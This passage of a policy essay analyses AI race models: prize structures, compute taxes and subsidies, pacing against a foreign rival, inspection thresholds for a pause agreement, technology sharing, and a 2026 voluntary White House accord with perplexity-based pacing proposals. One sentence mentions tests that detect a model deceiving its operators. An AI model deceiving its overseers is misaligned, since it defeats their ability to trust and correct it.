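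Another approach is to make winning matter less. If the winner's share of the industry's value fell from one half to one quarter, racing labs would cut their research share to 8.4% and the risk would fall to 49%. That is almost as good as a common rule with a year's delay, and it doesn't require anyone to monitor the labs' research.

A government could try to shrink the prize through its own purchases. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, model how a government can steer an AI race towards a safer result, and conclude that the teams' goals and the possibility of a "second prize" may be important. The fixed-prize model shows why a second prize could help. Two sides that compete for 200 units with *m* at 1 spend 50 each if the winner takes everything. If 50 of the 200 units go to the runner-up, winning is worth only 100 more than losing,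 and each side spends 25. The Pentagon could create a second prize by promising work to the two best labs instead of one, but this may attract more competitors.

Governments can also change the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. If the labs are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely only when extra computing power would add more risk through performance than it removes through safety. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If each 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2%, doubling the computing power a lab uses for both lowers those odds by 29%, so a tax on chips would help. If each 1% gain lowers the odds by only 0.5%, the same doubling raises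 them by 19%, and a tax would do harm.

Subsidising computing power is a risky way to improve safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a very large subsidy to one lab makes disaster unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, even if it goes to a careful lab, because the other lab cuts back on safety to keep up and the careful lab may not be able to compensate. When labs differed in how bad they thought a disaster would be, Jensen and colleagues often found it safer to subsidise the less worried one. They found these patterns by solving many numerical cases, not by proof. The result for very large subsidies also requires that performance has no value except for winning, which is unlikely to be true of AI.

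Subsidizing safety directly avoids some of these problems. Jensen and colleagues cite a model by Han and co-authors in which fines for unsafe development and subsidies for safe development both reduce risk under certain conditions, but only fines can hold back innovation too much. Either policy requires officials who can tell safe development from unsafe. Khlaaf and West complain that nobody can verify many of the labs' safety claims, and a subsidy inspector would face the same problem.

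### Slowing down while a foreign rival races

A domestic rule looks much weaker once another country is racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader's labs adopted the 0.06% research share, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

Gan's model bears directly on Amodei's proposal to slow American AI only as much as possible without letting China catch up. Among constant research shares that keep the leader ahead, Gan finds that 2.5% gives the world the best discounted chance of survival, lowering the global risk from 80% to 57%. A rule that sets research at 5% and safety at 25% lowers it to 41%. Pacing of this kind is worth having, but it reduces risk by far less than the 69 points that the same model gives for a country without foreign rivals.

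Even these reductions depend on the danger ending when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone from the second country's. If the second country's takeoff remains dangerous until it finishes, the risk is 83% under the first rule and 86% under the second, compared with 99% if nobody slows down.

The timing of the delay also matters. A government might let labs run at full speed until the monthly risk reached a ceiling, then slow them just enough to stay below it. In Gan's example, such a ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. Most of the delay comes at the end, when systems are most dangerous, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up. A limit that spreads the delay over the whole takeoff avoids this.

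Protecting models from theft can give the leader more time for safety research. A leader that stops completely stays ahead for 12 months, twice its initial lead, because the follower has fewer ideas left to copy as it catches up. Halving the rate at which ideas spread extends this to about 15 months. If the leader uses all the extra time for a longer pause with safety research, the global risk falls from 29% to 18%. However, better security also makes a lead more valuable.

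### Why an agreement has a clock

If both countries pause, neither loses ground by being careful, but each could gain by secretly continuing. Without inspection, they face a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

Suppose that inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *f* per month, and that the honest country must learn of it within *t* months to respond before the cheat overtakes it. The cheat escapes detection for that long with probability exp(−*ft*). If inspectors catch it in time, the honest country resumes racing and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore worth 1.0 + 2.2 × exp(−*ft*), and it doesn't pay if

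*ft* ≥ 0.383

With 12 months to respond, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough, because the cheat risks losing the benefits of the pause.

Inspection costs each country 27*f* in the example's units. Neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a joint race, so *f* can't exceed 0.056. Together, the two limits mean the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months.

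The response time shrinks because the countries keep building data centres during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the gap faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 if it starts after two. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the burden of inspection strict enough to deter cheating would outweigh the benefit of the pause.

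| Terms of a 36-month pause | Response time needed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. The 31.8-month limit differs from the others because by then the remaining pause is shorter than the time a cheating follower would need to catch up. The leader therefore restarts on schedule before the follower can overtake it.

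These dates depend heavily on the chosen payoffs, for which Gan says there is no evidence. When Gan uses the higher risks of the 75% scenario instead, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, and a cheat would know this. The example also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, even though the leader would still finish first if it restarted on schedule after 36 months.

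More equal rivals have less time. A follower that has the leader's computing power but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the basic inspection cost. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power, which falls between two of Gan's cases, with limits of 2.5 and 8 months. By comparison, in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China pause for five years.

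Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated despite the deterrent would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would require inspection about six times as intensive, far more than either country would pay for in the example.

### Inspection can endanger security

Gan's cost of inspection includes only the resources spent on it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who counts the chips in a military data centre also learns where it is, how powerful it is and perhaps how to attack it. If each unit of inspection harmed security as much as it cost in money, the total cost would double and the agreement in Gan's example could never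 start.

AI makes this objection harder to avoid because the same chips can run software for a hospital or a weapon. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) describes a system in which governments move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and ban training runs above a certain size. States may refuse to include chips at sensitive military sites. Even a compliant state may have to open classified research programmes to prove that they contain no forbidden AI work. As a last resort, states could switch chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. That would reveal less about what the chips do, but it would end their economic use.

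Better algorithms also bring the limit forward. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, this progress and Gan's growth in chips would together double a secret programme's effective computing power about every 3.3 months. Gan finds that doubling every three months brings the limit forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A pause would therefore probably have to restrict some research as well as large training runs, and a research group is easier to hide than a data centre. However, few people can advance the most capable systems, and their disappearance into a secret programme might attract attention.

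Barnett also gives a reason for states to reach an agreement before dangerous models exist. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a state has trained a dangerous model, it can't prove that it has deleted every copy.

### Sharing technology with a rival

In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule without anyone ordering them to. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move every lab forward, so it would bear the full hazard of its own discoveries. But even a short delay in publication, or any research kept secret, would restore part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also read the findings.

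Models of armed rivals are less encouraging. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022) uses a guns-versus-butter model in which a technological leader can offer its methods to a laggard. If the technology improves the production of both guns and butter, both countries arm more after the transfer. The leader may refuse to share, especially if the laggard is far behind and much of each country's output can be seized. If the technology improves only butter production, the laggard arms less because it now gives up more butter for each gun. The leader arms more because there is more to seize, but total arming falls. The laggard may then refuse the technology to avoid provoking the leader.

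The two results differ because publication removes the advantage labs are competing for, while the armed rivals still have something to fight over after the transfer. Camacho and colleagues' distinction suggests that states should choose carefully which safety methods they share. A method that makes AI follow orders more reliably could improve a rival's weapons, whereas a test that detects whether a model is deceiving its operators might improve them less. In practice, many methods would both make AI follow orders more reliably and help detect deception.

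Sharing safety knowledge could greatly reduce risk. Gan considers a case where the leader pauses for 12 months and both countries' takeoffs then run to completion. The global risk is 94% if the follower relies on its own weaker safety research, but 47% if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

A leader can also offer a laggard some technology in exchange for leaving the race. Jensen and colleagues describe a model of this trade by Stafford and Trager, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the model, the trade works only if the laggard is far enough behind, because one with a good chance of winning would want too much in return. It therefore suits a country such as Britain better than China.

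### The White House accord and proposals for pacing

The American government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They signed it at the meeting that Basu summed up as telling companies to police themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

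Gan concludes that audits will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from arriving a month earlier. Audits could lead labs to spend more on safety, but the effect would be limited, as in the example where safety's share rises to 25%. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. In Gan's model, that wouldn't slow the race either, because each lab could still choose its speed under a binding audit.

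This verdict assumes that an audit never delays a model, but bad test results sometimes do, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If outside auditors could hold back every lab's models by the same standard, they would in effect impose a speed limit on the dangerous ones. Audits could also help labs check on each other, which Fudenberg and Koh found can sustain a slower pace when the danger is high enough. Gan's model excludes this kind of cooperation because its labs choose their speed once and can't respond to one another. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and labs can't respond to a rival's restraint unless they can see it.

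The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards, which could lead to a common rule. But competitors who agree to slow their research may violate antitrust law. Gan argues that the authorities should distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something closer to a common rule. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

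If the limits applied to every lab, none could gain by reaching the next limit first and going straight past it. Labs would still race to each limit, but they would also race to produce acceptable safeguards. That second race might be useful, because labs would have to do safety work to get ahead, rather than falling behind by doing it.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. The measure's gaps are a serious weakness in a contest, because labs would keep competing through improvements that don't raise their score and so don't trigger new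 safety requirements.

Limiting the share of computing power used for research, as in Gan's common rule, would avoid having to measure capability. But labs could relabel research as safety work or customer service, and inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. If capability limits applied only to American labs, they could, like Gan's monthly risk ceiling, slow the leader most when its systems and those of a rival catching up were most dangerous.
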